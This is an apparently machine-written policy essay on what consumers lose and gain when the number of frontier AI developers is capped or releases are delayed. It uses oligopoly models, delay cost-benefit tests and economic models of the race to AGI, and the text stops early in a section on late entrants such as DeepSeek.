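# Limiting the Number of Frontier AI Developers and Delaying Releases: What Consumers Lose and Gain

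## How fewer developers and later releases affect consumers

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose systems of their day, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Some researchers and company heads fear that these systems could cause harm on a very large scale. Two proposed remedies are to let fewer companies build the models and to release them later. Fewer sellers can mean higher prices and less choice, and a later release means consumers wait longer for a better product. Whether the added safety justifies these losses depends on how the market works and on whose losses one counts.

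Frontier developers are the few companies that train models at or near the highest level of capability available. *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and "maybe xAI", with a larger group some months behind. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets*, a policy brief with data to April 2026, counts eight because it includes every developer whose model is the best on sale at its price.

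Frontier AI developers spend a great deal before the first sale. They rent or buy specialised chips by the thousand, run them for months to train a model and pay researchers throughout. Economists call this a fixed cost because it is the same whether a thousand people then use the model or a hundred million. Answering one more question costs little by comparison. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), which reports on the prospectus Anthropic filed in October 2026, the company took in $16.29 billion in the first half of the year and spent $8.95 billion on computing. Serving customers accounted for only $2.38 billion of that spending, while training, research and internal use took an estimated $5.93 billion or more. Anthropic kept about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after serving costs, and 66 cents after marketing and partner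 fees as well. These figures cover one company over half a year, and its serving costs were low partly because it had too little capacity to meet demand.

Some of the cost of serving users is also fixed once a developer has signed contracts for computing capacity. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, counts $630 billion in such contracts for Anthropic. The company cannot cancel 70 per cent of them by value, so it owes that money however many users it has. Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra, in *Concentrating Intelligence*, find economies of scale and scope that may push the industry towards fewer suppliers, although they describe competition among the current leaders as fierce.

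### Four measures

An entry cap limits how many companies may develop frontier models, either directly or through a limited supply of licences. Licensing does not cap entry if the government grants a licence to every applicant that meets a safety standard. The number of developers then depends on how many companies find the standard worth the cost of meeting it. A release delay is the added time between when a developer could sell a model and when it does. In a restricted release, the developer gives only selected users access to the model or its most dangerous functions.

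A cap affects consumers through prices and choice, possibly for years. A delay temporarily keeps a new model from everyone who would have used it, while a restricted release keeps it only from those the developer excludes. In practice the measures overlap. A licence that requires months of testing before each sale also delays release, and one that only a very rich company can afford comes close to a cap.

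### Surplus and harm to others

Consumer surplus is what a product is worth to its buyers minus what they pay for it. Someone who would pay up to $50 a month for an AI subscription and gets it for $20 has a surplus of $30 a month, and the market's consumer surplus is the sum across all buyers. Total surplus is consumer surplus plus producers' profits after fixed costs, without subtracting any harm to third parties.

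External harm is damage a model does to people other than its developer and paying users. For example, a hospital suffers external harm if it loses its records to an attacker using an AI tool the hospital never bought. *From Principles to Rules* (2024), a proposal for regulating frontier AI, gives such harm as one reason governments should not leave safety to the industry. It adds that compensation for some of this harm could exceed what a developer can pay. A court can order a company to pay for damage it has done, but only up to what the company owns.

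A measure can raise total surplus and still hurt consumers, because total surplus counts a dollar the same whether it goes to a buyer or a seller. When a price goes up, most of what buyers lose goes to sellers, so that part cancels out in the total. If the measure also saves fixed costs, the total can rise. The companies keep that saving unless a tax or fee moves it elsewhere.

### Five companies or two

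Suppose that several companies sell the same service. Each decides how much to supply, taking the others' supply as given, and the price settles at the level that sells the whole amount. This is called Cournot competition, after the nineteenth-century economist Antoine Cournot. The model fits AI reasonably well because developers must order computing capacity long before they sell it. Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Tom's Hardware.

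Suppose the price is a − Q, where Q is the total quantity supplied, and a is 12 more than the cost of one unit. Each company also pays a fixed cost of 4. With N companies in the market, a company that supplies q units earns q × (12 − Q) before its fixed cost. It earns the most by supplying 12/(N + 1) units if the others do the same. The price then exceeds the unit cost by 12/(N + 1), so each company earns (12/(N + 1))² before its fixed cost. Consumer surplus is the triangle under the demand line and above the price, with area Q²/2.

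| Companies | Total output | Price above unit cost | Consumer surplus | Profits after fixed costs | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 18 | 32 | 50 |
| 2 | 8 | 4 | 32 | 24 | 56 |
| 3 | 9 | 3 | 40.5 | 15 | 55.5 |
| 4 | 9.6 | 2.4 | 46.1 | 7.0 | 53.1 |
| 5 | 10 | 2 | 50 | 0 | 50 |

If any company may enter, companies keep entering until there are five, because a sixth could not recover its fixed cost of 4. Consumer surplus is then 50 and profits are zero. If a government allows only two companies, consumer surplus falls to 32, but total surplus after fixed costs rises from 50 to 56. Of the 18 that consumers lose, 16 is the extra 2 they pay on each of the 8 units they still buy, and 2 is the surplus they lose on the units they no longer buy. Society saves 12 by avoiding three fixed costs but forgoes two units of output that were worth 6 more than they cost to produce. Companies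 receive the whole net gain of 6, plus the 18 that consumers lose.

The third company's entry is profitable but wasteful. With two companies in the market, each sells 4 units. With three, each sells 3, so total output grows by 1 and the newcomer takes its other 2 units from its rivals. It earns 9 and pays a fixed cost of 4, which leaves a profit of 5. But the extra unit of service is worth only 3.5 more than its unit cost, which is less than the fixed cost of 4, so consumers and companies together lose 0.5.

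Mankiw and Whinston (1986), in *Free entry and social inefficiency*, call this the business-stealing effect and show that it leads to too many companies in a wide class of markets. Their central equation, in slightly simpler notation, is

W′(N) = π(N) + N × (P − c′) × dq/dN

W is total surplus, π(N) is each company's profit after fixed costs, P − c′ is the gap between the price and the cost of one more unit, and dq/dN is the change in each company's output when another enters. When new companies take sales from existing ones, dq/dN is negative, and so is the last term. Entry stops when π(N) reaches zero. W′(N) is then negative, so the last companies to enter have reduced total surplus. The proof assumes only that total output rises with the number of companies, output per company falls, and the price does not drop below the cost of one more unit.

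For straight-line demand, as in the table, Mankiw and Whinston calculate that seven companies enter where three would be best, and twenty-six where eight would be. The loss is smaller than those numbers suggest, at 7.8 per cent of the surplus the market could yield without fixed costs where seven enter, and 3.8 per cent where twenty-six do. Because the number of companies must be whole, free entry can also bring in too few, but never by more than one. Amir, De Castro and Koutsougeras (2014), in *Free entry versus socially optimal entry*, extend the finding to markets with limited increasing returns to scale in production, which is closer to conditions in AI.

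A single company is still not the best arrangement in the example. It could supply any given quantity at the lowest cost because it would pay the fixed cost only once, and Goldstein and Salib define a natural monopoly by this cost advantage. But without a competitor, it holds output down to 6 units. Although a second company adds a fixed cost of 4, it raises total output, and the extra units are worth 10 more than the unit cost of producing them.

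How a government reduces the number of developers matters as much as the number itself. With three companies, consumer surplus is 40.5 whatever the method. Under a cap, the companies keep 15 in profits. If the government instead charges a licence fee of 5, the kind of entry tax that Mankiw and Whinston mention as a remedy, three companies still remain, but the treasury collects the 15. That is more than enough to repay consumers the 9.5 they lose compared with free entry. If the licence has no fee but requires each company to spend 5 on tests and documents, three companies can still break even, but the 15 is used up and total surplus falls to 40.5. Such a licence is worth having only if the tests and the smaller number of developers together prevent at least 9.5 in external harm.

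### Adding the harm

Now suppose each developer causes an expected external harm of h. This could be the chance that the developer has a serious accident, or loses its model to thieves, multiplied by the damage that would follow. After subtracting this harm, total surplus is 50 − h with one developer and 56 − 2h with two, so one is better than two only if h exceeds 6. That is a large harm for a market whose total surplus is 56. Moving from two developers to one also takes away 14 of consumers' 32 in surplus. If h is above 50, society does better with no developer.

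The result depends on harm growing with the number of developers. If harm grows with the amount of use instead, going from two companies to one removes only a quarter of it, because output falls from 8 to 6. If the danger comes from haste, it depends on how hard the remaining companies race, and the number of companies is a poor measure of that.

The best number of companies also depends on how they behave once they are in the market. Mankiw and Whinston work through two alternatives to quantity competition, and the invented numbers can be applied to both. Companies that act as a cartel sell 6 units in total however many there are, so a second company adds only another fixed cost, and one is best even when h is zero. If companies undercut each other on price, two are enough to drive it down to the unit cost. Consumers then get a surplus of 72, each company loses its fixed cost of 4, and total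 surplus is 64. In this case h must exceed 14 before one developer is better than two. But the second company would not enter voluntarily, because it could never recover its fixed cost. The unregulated market then has too few companies, and Mankiw and Whinston put the loss at close to a quarter of the potential surplus when fixed costs are small.

Which of these resembles AI is debatable. *Up the Stack*, an essay on the business of selling access to models, describes them as largely undifferentiated and easy to switch between, and expects competition to push prices towards the cost of serving them. Anthropic's 85 cents on the dollar is far from that. If prices do fall that far, consumers would lose more from a cap than the table suggests, and the companies would have trouble paying for training with or without a cap.

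### What the example leaves out

The invented market leaves out improvement, although nearly everything in AI is improving. The OECD's quality-adjusted index of language-model prices fell by nearly 80 per cent between January 2024 and April 2026, more than the example could produce by going from one company to five. A small effect on innovation would therefore overturn the ranking. If competition among five companies made the service better or cheaper, so that *a* minus unit cost rose from 12 to a little over 12.5, five companies would match two in total surplus, and consumers would gain even more from having five instead of two.

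Goldstein and Salib, however, argue that some market power may benefit buyers in the long run, because the prospect of profit encourages companies to invent, as it does under a patent. They draw on the growth theory of Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, and use the argument to oppose regulating prices and breaking up market power in an industry they regard as fiercely competitive. The argument is weaker as support for a cap, which would protect the companies allowed under it from newcomers whether or not they kept inventing.

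The companies in the example also sell identical services. When products differ, a newcomer's product suits some buyers better than the existing ones, but its price cannot capture all of that benefit. Mankiw and Whinston show that this gain from variety counteracts business stealing and can reverse the result, so that free entry brings in too few companies. Theory alone cannot settle which effect is larger, because that depends on the shape of demand. Steven Berry and Joel Waldfogel studied the question in *Free Entry and Social Inefficiency in Radio Broadcasting*, using listening figures, advertising prices and station counts from 135 American metropolitan markets. They also note that lower prices or more variety can offset business stealing. For AI, the answer depends on how much a fifth model does for its users that the other four do not.

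Prices also don't reflect quality of service, such as usage limits, outages, privacy and whether the company withdraws a model that a subscriber has built her work around. A seller with fewer rivals can let its service get worse without changing its prices. Customers also have fewer alternatives when a developer fails if there are two developers instead of five.

### When a delay pays

A delay leaves the number of companies alone and takes time from the users. The test for it is short. A delay pays if the fall in expected harm exceeds the surplus lost while people wait. In symbols, it pays if

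Δp × L > g × V × T

where Δp is the fall in the probability of a disaster that the delay brings about, L the loss if the disaster happens, V the yearly value of the present service to its users beyond what they pay, g the fraction that the new model would add, and T the length of the delay in years.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a service is worth $120 billion a year to its users in this sense, and that a new model would add 10 per cent, or $12 billion a year. A three-month delay would cost users $3 billion. They keep the old model in the meantime, so they don't lose the full $30 billion that the service is worth over three months. The delay breaks even if it lowers the probability of a $3 trillion loss by one in a thousand, say from five in a thousand to four, because that reduces the expected loss by $3 billion.

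The delay must reduce the probability by more if it causes other losses. If the developer would have earned $1 billion from the new model in those three months, the loss of total surplus is $4 billion, and the break-even reduction is one in 750. If ten yearly successors, each adding another $12 billion a year, also arrive three months late, users lose $30 billion before discounting, and the break-even reduction rises to one in 100. If only one developer waits, its customers can switch to a rival's new model, so they lose less than $3 billion, but the delay also improves safety less.

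On the other side of the test, Δp is only the change in risk caused by waiting, which may be a small part of the total risk or none of it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a game-theoretic model of two competing AI firms, gives one explanation of where that change could come from. In the model, the hazard (the rate at which a catastrophe occurs, given that it has not yet occurred) is positive only when the leading firm's capabilities are ahead of the state of safety. As this gap widens, the hazard rises or stays the same, and each further step adds no more than the one before. On this account, three months of safety research are useful if they narrow the gap, and most useful when the gap is nearly closed. If the developer spends the three months training a stronger model, the gap may well grow, and holding back sales of the finished model will have cost its users $3 billion without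 reducing the risk.

Even when a delay's total gains equal its total losses, some people lose and others gain. Suppose the service has one billion users in a world of eight billion people, and a disaster would harm everyone equally. Each user gives up $3 worth of better service, and each person on Earth gains about 38 cents in lower expected harm, so users lose a net $2.62 each. Users would break even only if the delay lowered the probability of disaster by eight in a thousand. Their net loss from a break-even delay shrinks as AI spreads, because the people who wait and the people at risk become the same people.

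A restricted release can cut the cost of waiting. Suppose that the selected users account for 40 per cent of the new model's added value, and that excluding everyone else still prevents 90 per cent of the harm that a full delay would prevent. The cost over three months drops from $3 billion to $1.8 billion. The restriction then breaks even if a full delay would have lowered the probability of harm by one in 1,500, whereas the full delay itself needs a reduction of one in 1,000. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026), a formal model of how AI companies that also sell applications may shut out rivals, similarly finds that limiting access to the top tier can raise welfare when the expected damage is large and the limits prevent much of it. This holds even though the developer has a private motive to keep competitors away from its best model. The OECD brief cites Anthropic's release of its Mythos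 models to a select group of companies, for cybersecurity reasons, as a case in which early partners may gain an undue advantage. Customers of those partners' competitors bear part of the resulting loss, which the $1.8 billion does not include.

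## A cap on developers in models of the race to AGI

Several economists have modelled whether companies race less hard to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) when fewer of them are competing. AGI means systems that can do a wide range of intellectual work at or beyond human level. In these models, the first company to build AGI wins a large prize, and safety precautions slow companies down. Having fewer companies is safer in most of the models, but the effect of going from three to two ranges from a large gain in safety to a slight loss.

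### Why more teams may take less care

The claim that more teams can mean less safety comes from *Racing to the Precipice* by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, a 2013 report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute that appeared in a journal in 2016. In their model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works and 0 if there is a disaster, so e measures how much the team minds losing.

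Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, however many rivals it has. Winning is worth s × e more than letting an equally careful rival win, so the gain is ε × s × e/μ. The cost is a higher risk of disaster, but that matters only if the team wins, and its chance of winning is 1/n. The cost is therefore ε/n. Teams stop cutting corners when the gain equals the cost, which happens at s = μ/(e × n). The probability of disaster is then

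1 − μ/(e × n)

or zero if μ is at least e × n. If e and μ are both 1, this comes to 50 per cent with two teams, 67 per cent with three and 80 per cent with five. An extra team leaves the reward for cutting corners unchanged. But it makes each team less likely to be the winner, so each has less to fear from its own carelessness.

The result can reverse if each team knows its own capability but not its rivals'. Only weak teams then take risks, and the winner of a large field is less likely to be weak. With e at 0.5 and μ at 2, the probability of disaster is 19 per cent with two teams and 44 per cent with five. When μ is 5, so that skill matters much more than corner-cutting, the probability is already small with two teams, at 3 per cent, and falls to 1.3 per cent with five. Armstrong and colleagues advise encouraging teams to merge, and think splitting them would help only in very specific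 situations.

They also warn that teams tend to take more risks when they know one another's capabilities. According to *Information Hazards in AI Races*, a later reply, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only if a lead in capability largely decides the race. Otherwise public knowledge is safer, because teams that learn they are far apart compete less. A licensing scheme that made developers publish their capabilities could therefore raise or lower the risk, regardless of how it changed the number of developers.

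### Spreading the same resources over more companies

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model companies that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a company's chance of being first, while safety lowers the probability that its AGI is catastrophic. When the same total resources are spread over more companies, they put a larger share into speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

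The model also has a critical number of companies, above which they expect to lose from AGI rather than gain, but race anyway. An invented example, simpler than the model, shows how this can happen. Suppose that the winner earns 12 if its AGI is safe, that every company loses 12 if AGI brings doom, and that the probability of doom is 20 per cent. Before anyone knows who will win, the arrival of AGI is worth 9.6/N − 2.4 to each of N equal companies. With three companies that is 0.8, with four it is zero, and with five it is −0.48. Five companies would each prefer that nobody built AGI, but a company that drops out still suffers if a rival's AGI goes wrong, and it gives up its own chance at the prize. Dziuda gives this explanation in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she and Bueno de Mesquita teach.

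Giving every company more resources always brings AGI closer. It also lowers the risk of doom when there are fewer companies than the critical number, and raises it when there are more. The invented figures suggest why. For a company that wins the race today, AGI is worth 7.2 on average (9.6 minus 2.4). The alternative is to let the race continue, and it will end sooner if all the companies have more chips. With three companies, the end of the race is worth 0.8 to each, so an earlier end makes the alternative better. The advantage of winning at once shrinks from 7.2 towards 6.4, which weakens the temptation to take resources from safety. With five companies, the end of the race is worth less than nothing to each, so an earlier end makes the alternative worse. The advantage of winning at once grows towards 7.68, and the companies become less careful. The example assumes that risk depends on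 how a company divides its resources, not on how much it has in total.

This is why the authors would pair fewer competitors with support for those that remain. Dziuda told UChicago Harris that the answer is not always to tax or restrict resources. Policy can also limit the number of competitors and then give them room to pursue both safety and new capability. The limit has to come first, because the same support would make a race among many developers more dangerous. Consumers would wait less for new releases than under a limit alone, but they would still have fewer sellers to choose from and might pay for the support as taxpayers.

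The abstract says that consolidation can improve welfare in some environments, but it doesn't mention prices or consumer surplus, so this is not evidence that buyers would be better off. The abstract also lists cautious public entry among the policies that can improve welfare. A government project that put safety first would add a developer but might still make the race safer, because private companies would respond by taking more care. A cap based only on the number of developers would exclude such a project.

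### A model in which two is the worst number

An earlier paper by one of the three authors, *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), reached nearly the opposite result. In its model, companies choose how loosely to restrain a technology. Looser restraints make the technology more competitive, but nobody knows how loose is too loose, and the least careful company sets the risk for everyone. A single developer is fairly safe because it has no one to outdo. Recklessness is highest with two developers and falls as more join, because a slight advantage is less likely to change who wins in a larger field.

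In Polborn's condition for an equilibrium, the pressure to loosen restraints is proportional to

(N − 1) × v / (N × (N + v))

where v is the value of winning to the most reckless company, measured against its loss from a catastrophe. If v is 0.5, the pressure is 0.100 with two companies, 0.095 with three and 0.073 with five. Going from three to two makes matters worse, though only by about 5 per cent. If v is 3, the pressure is 0.300 with two and 0.333 with three, so the smaller field is safer. The switch comes at v = 1. Polborn's warning about two competitors therefore applies to companies that fear the catastrophe more than they want the prize, which should include any company whose own staff would be among the victims.

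The two papers' results differ partly because safety doesn't directly use up resources in the earlier one, where a company only has to forbid its AI to do certain things on its own. In the later paper, safety uses chips and researchers that could have gone into speed. Frontier developers face both kinds of choice. The models' results are closer for a cut from two companies to one. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, also find that two rivals push the technology at least as far as a monopolist would. However, consumers lose the most under a monopoly.

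### Gan's racing condition

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), by Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, presents a quantitative model of companies racing through a takeoff period. The period begins with AI that automates machine learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company's computing power, or compute, doubles every six months. The company devotes a fixed share of its compute to capability research, which makes models stronger, and 5 per cent to safety research, and uses the rest to serve customers.

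The catastrophe in the model is a loss of control over AI or a similar failure. Part of the hazard accumulates each month that an AI system of a given capability is in use, and the rest comes from each step up to a stronger system. Knowledge from safety research lowers both. A slower company reaches each level of capability with more knowledge but spends longer exposed at that level. Gan defines the value of a month, V, as the net amount by which one more month of delay lowers the cumulative hazard. If the cumulative hazard is H, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), so a hazard of 1.39 corresponds to a probability of 75 per cent.

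A company's payoff is

e^(−H) × e^(−rT) × (B + Π × p)

The first factor is the probability that no developer causes a catastrophe. The second discounts for the arrival date T at a monthly rate r. B is what a surviving company is worth whether or not it wins, Π is the commercial prize, and p is the company's chance of winning it. Each month of head start multiplies the company's odds against a rival by e^κ, so κ measures how much winning the prize depends on speed.

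Now let one of N equal companies consider finishing a month sooner.

1. It discounts its payoff by a month less, which is a proportional gain of r.
2. Its chance of winning rises by κ(N − 1)/N². As a proportion of its payoff this is worth κ(N − 1)π/N, where π is the prize's share of the whole industry's final value, Π/(Π + N × B).
3. Its own research produces one Nth of the industry's hazard, so the hazard rises by V/N. This threatens all N companies, but the company counts only the threat to itself.

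The company is content with its speed when the cost in the third step equals the gains in the first two. Multiplying through by N gives

V = r + (N − 1)r + κ(N − 1)π

The first term on the right is discounting, the second reflects the losses to other companies that this company ignores, and the third is the contest for the prize. Gan calls the contest a form of business stealing because any increase in one company's odds of winning reduces its rivals' odds. If a common rule sets the same research share for every company, they all finish together, and someone wins the prize regardless of speed. The second and third terms then disappear, leaving V = r.

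Gan sets r at 0.25 per cent a month, κ at 7.5 per cent and π at one half for three companies. The right-hand side is then 0.25 + 0.5 + 7.5, or about 8.3 per cent. A racing company waits another month only if the wait lowers cumulative hazard by at least 0.083. Under the common rule, a reduction of 0.0025 is enough. The racing threshold is 5.0 per cent with two companies and 10.6 per cent with four, so each company is less willing to wait as the number of companies grows.

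### From three developers to two

Gan's main results are as follows.

| Arrangement | Compute used for capability research | Length of takeoff, months | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four or five companies race | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Two companies race | 11% | 27.7 | 53% |
| Three companies, common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |
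| Three companies, prize independent of speed | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Three companies, common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

In this model, removing the fifth company would have no effect, because four companies already put all available compute into research. Removing the fourth lowers the probability of catastrophe by 6 percentage points, and removing the third lowers it by another 22. That last step achieves about a third of the reduction that the common rule would, and it delays the end of the takeoff by almost ten months. A cap on developers therefore also causes delay, so consumers would lose from both the delay and having fewer developers.

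With a single company, the racing condition reduces to V = r. A monopolist would choose the same pace as under the common rule, which would lower the risk to 6 per cent. Most of the risk reduction that a cap can achieve in this model comes from removing the last competitor.

If one of three companies slows alone to the common rule's pace, the other two cut research only from 50 to 35 per cent of their compute. The risk falls to 57 per cent, a drop 27 per cent as large as the one under the common rule. Gan shows that rivals respond to a small slowdown by slowing down too if the ratio of Π to B exceeds N(N − 2), where N is the number of companies, and speed up if it is below that. The threshold is 0 for two companies, 3 for three and 8 for four. Gan assumes a ratio of 3, so if one company slowed slightly, its rival would slow down in a field of two, but its rivals would speed up in a field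 of four. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, however, expect competitors to slow down in response to commitments to go slowly.

### Where the percentages come from

Gan took the 75 per cent, the 18 months and the number of companies from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. These figures are judgments about a scenario. Gan chose κ so that three racing companies would devote half of their compute to research. At this value, a year's head start multiplies a company's odds against a rival by 2.5. The contest accounts for 94 per cent of the difference between racing and the common rule in the racing condition, largely because of how Gan chose κ. Discounting and the uncounted hazard alone could not explain such a fast race, so the contest had to account for the rest.

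The effect on risk is harder to divide between the two causes because each multiplies the other. If the prize no longer depended on speed, the risk would fall from 75 to 12 per cent, which is 91 per cent of the way to its level under the common rule. If companies first counted all the hazard from their own research, the risk would fall to 33 per cent, and removing the contest afterwards would close the remaining 39 per cent of the gap. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65 per cent of the reduction.

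If the assumed risk at full speed is 25 per cent, the common rule lowers it to 3.8 per cent. The gap between racing and the common rule shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21, and the contest's average share of that gap drops to 44 per cent. If the assumed risk is below about 11.8 per cent, or the takeoff is shorter than about 13 months, no value of κ makes three companies race at the assumed speed. A reader who thinks the risk at full speed is 10 per cent therefore cannot use the model to assess a cap. The surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites report medians of 5 to 10 per cent, but these are not directly comparable with Gan's probability, which is conditional on a takeoff at full speed.

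The main calculation also assumes that the industry's total hazard at a given research share stays the same regardless of the number of companies, so each company is more dangerous in a field of two than in a field of three. Gan also works out the case in which every developer adds its own fixed hazard. The right-hand side of the racing condition is then 7.5 per cent for two companies, 8.3 for three, 8.0 for four and 7.5 for five. Entry beyond the third company therefore slows each one down, and companies in a field of five research no faster than companies in a field of two. Total risk still rises with the number of companies in all of Gan's cases, because there are more sources of it. Gan's other figures imply that the risk with two developers is between 51 and 60 per cent, so moving from three developers to two would reduce risk by 15 to 24 percentage points instead of 22.

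The effect of a cap also depends on what happens to the third company's chips. In Gan's model, they leave the race when the company does. If a government capped licences without limiting compute, the other two companies might buy the chips, and each would then have 50% more computing capacity. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues hold the industry's total resources fixed when they vary the number of companies, and still find that a race with fewer companies is safer. But their result does not show that the risk in Gan's model would still fall by 22 points.

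Gan's model leaves consumer surplus out of its payoffs, which is its largest omission for a question about consumers. Serving customers uses compute in the model, but earns the companies nothing before the end of the takeoff. With four or five companies, research takes 95 per cent of compute and safety the other 5, so nobody sells anything for more than a year. Actual developers depend on sales and investors to pay for their chips. Counting sales revenue would give the model's companies a reason to keep serving customers, and would probably reduce the difference between three companies and four.

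When two companies race, each has 84 per cent of its compute left for customers, compared with 45 per cent when three race. Total compute for customers is about a quarter higher with two, even though the third company's chips are gone. A cap might therefore give consumers more of an older product. Gan warns that the model has no prices or demand, so it cannot show that consumers gain. As in the quantity-competition example, two sellers would also have a reason to leave some of this capacity idle.

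The common rule also doesn't measure what is best for society, because it maximises only the companies' combined payoff. Counting what the public would lose in a catastrophe would favour an even slower pace, while counting what consumers lose by waiting 69 months would favour a faster one.

### Slowing the race without removing a company

According to the table, a common rule that delays the end of the takeoff by at most 12 months leaves a risk of 47 per cent, compared with 53 per cent under a cap of two. The rule takes 2.3 months longer than the cap, but consumers keep all three sellers. A cap is easier to enforce, since counting companies is easier than measuring how they divide their compute. Under the common rule, a company that secretly sped up would still improve its odds of winning the prize.

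Open publication could remove the race altogether. If every developer published its capability findings immediately, all would work from one shared frontier and none could get ahead. Each company's research would also change everyone's hazard and everyone's arrival date in the same proportion, so each company would weigh the two as the common rule does. Gan shows that the condition becomes V = r with any number of companies. Consumers would keep their choice of sellers but would wait as long for the next advance as under the common rule. In practice, publishing delays give the discoverer a head start, companies keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read what the others publish. The model also keeps the prize in place when no company can win it by being better, so it does not address whether companies would continue paying for research that their competitors get for free.

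A weaker contest would also reduce the risk. If speed had half as much effect on who wins the prize, three companies would use 8 per cent of their compute for research and the risk would be 49 per cent, again below the figure for two companies. Gan says arriving first may not decide who leads, and gives as one reason that customers can switch to a later model. Rules that let users move their data and software easily between developers would make speed matter less, and consumers would benefit from them anyway. Nobody has measured how far such rules would reduce κ.

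Requiring more safety work reduces the risk less if companies can still choose their speed. If every company had to give safety 25 per cent of its compute instead of 5, three racing companies would raise their research share from 50 to 75 per cent. The risk would drop to 53.6 per cent, about the same as with a cap of two, but no compute would be left for customers. With the same safety share and a common rule on research, the risk would be 4.1 per cent. Gan applies this to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026 on safety controls and audits. Since the Accord lets each company choose its speed, it does not slow the race in the model. Its audits could still lower the risk by improving safety work. But if they made safety research more productive, companies would race faster and lose between 26 and 34 per cent of the gain. This assumes that the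 audits work, which Gan doesn't test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that evidence on the long-term effectiveness of leading developers' voluntary measures is limited.

### How much consumers could give up

The earlier invented figures were a $3 trillion catastrophe and a service worth $120 billion a year to its users. With those figures, moving from three developers to two would lower expected harm by $660 billion, based on Gan's 22 percentage points. As a rough estimate that leaves out companies' profits, the move is worthwhile if consumers lose less than that.

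In the quantity-competition example, consumer surplus falls by 21 per cent, from 40.5 to 32, when the number of companies drops from three to two. At that rate, the loss on $120 billion a year over the 27.7 months of the longer takeoff is $58 billion. Consumers also get the finished AI 9.7 months later. If it would double the value of the service, adding another $120 billion a year, the wait costs them $97 billion. The total loss is $155 billion, so the cap passes the test by a wide margin. It would still break even if it lowered the probability of catastrophe by just over 5 percentage points.

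That margin is safer in some models than in others. Gan does not report the risk with two developers when the assumed risk is 25 per cent. If the cap again achieved a third of the common rule's reduction, it would cut the risk by about 7 percentage points, which is worth roughly $200 billion, and would barely pass the test. In Polborn's model, if companies fear the catastrophe more than they want the prize, going from three developers to two does not reduce the risk, so consumers should give up nothing for it. The test is easier to pass if the loss from catastrophe is larger than $3 trillion, which is a low figure for a permanent loss of human control, and harder if the AI is more valuable. If the finished AI added $1.2 trillion a year, the wait alone would cost $970 billion.

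The cap is better than nothing, but under the model's assumptions the common rule with at most 12 months' delay is better still. The rule lowers the risk by 28 points, worth $840 billion, and costs consumers $120 billion in waiting and nothing in higher prices. Its net gain is $720 billion, compared with $505 billion for the cap. The cap does better than the rule only if the finished AI adds more than about $1.2 trillion a year, and at that point neither measure is worth its cost. So for the cap to be the better policy, the common rule would have to be much harder to enforce than the model assumes.

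The companion paper *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) measures more directly what consumers give up for safety. It models a regulator that divides one developer's compute among customers, capability research and safety research, and limits how much service customers may lose. If they may lose up to 11.5 per cent of the services they would have received during the takeoff, moving compute from customers to safety research cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent, or to 14 per cent if the risk at full speed is 25 per cent. The regulator does best by taking more of the compute early, when customers lose less and the resulting knowledge protects a longer stretch of development. If the services are valued at $120 billion a year over 18 months, customers lose about $21 billion, for slightly more safety than the cap on developers would provide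 at a cost of $155 billion. The comparison favours the compute rule because the model's developer has no rivals. With rivals, the regulator would also have to hold every company's research share fixed, or the companies would use up part of the gain by racing faster.

The regulator could instead take the compute from capability research, so that customers keep their present service but wait longer for better models. If customers would receive more than 63.5 per cent of all compute once the takeoff is over, they gain so much from finishing early that they do better to accept tighter usage limits now. Below that, some of the compute should come from research. But when a developer already gives more than about 64 per cent of its compute to research, slowing research causes so little delay that it is the better option for customers even if they could use all the compute it frees. Gan cites one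 developer whose 2026 accounts show at least 73 per cent of its compute spending going to uses other than serving paying customers, and concludes from those figures that the compute should come from capability research.

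## DeepSeek and other late entrants: what a cap would have excluded

An entry cap also shuts out companies that have not yet caught up. In early 2024 these included Elon Musk's xAI and the Chinese developer DeepSeek. According to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), DeepSeek's R1 model of January 2025 led investors to think that reasoning near the frontier might cost a small fraction of what they had assumed. R1 was open-weight, so anyone could download and run it. If a cap had kept such companies out, consumers would probably have lost the most in the cheaper part of the market, where prices fell fastest, though it is harder to say how much of that fall the entrants caused.

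### A cap set in February 2024

Suppose regulators had frozen the field in February 2024 by licensing only the developers with the best models. In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, Vipra and Korinek (2024) ranked that month's leading developers by their scores on MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects. OpenAI scored 90.1 and Google DeepMind 90.0, followed by Mistral of France (81.2), Inflection (79.6), the Chinese company 01.AI (78.8), Anthropic (78.5) and Alibaba (77.4). Neither xAI nor DeepSeek was on the list.

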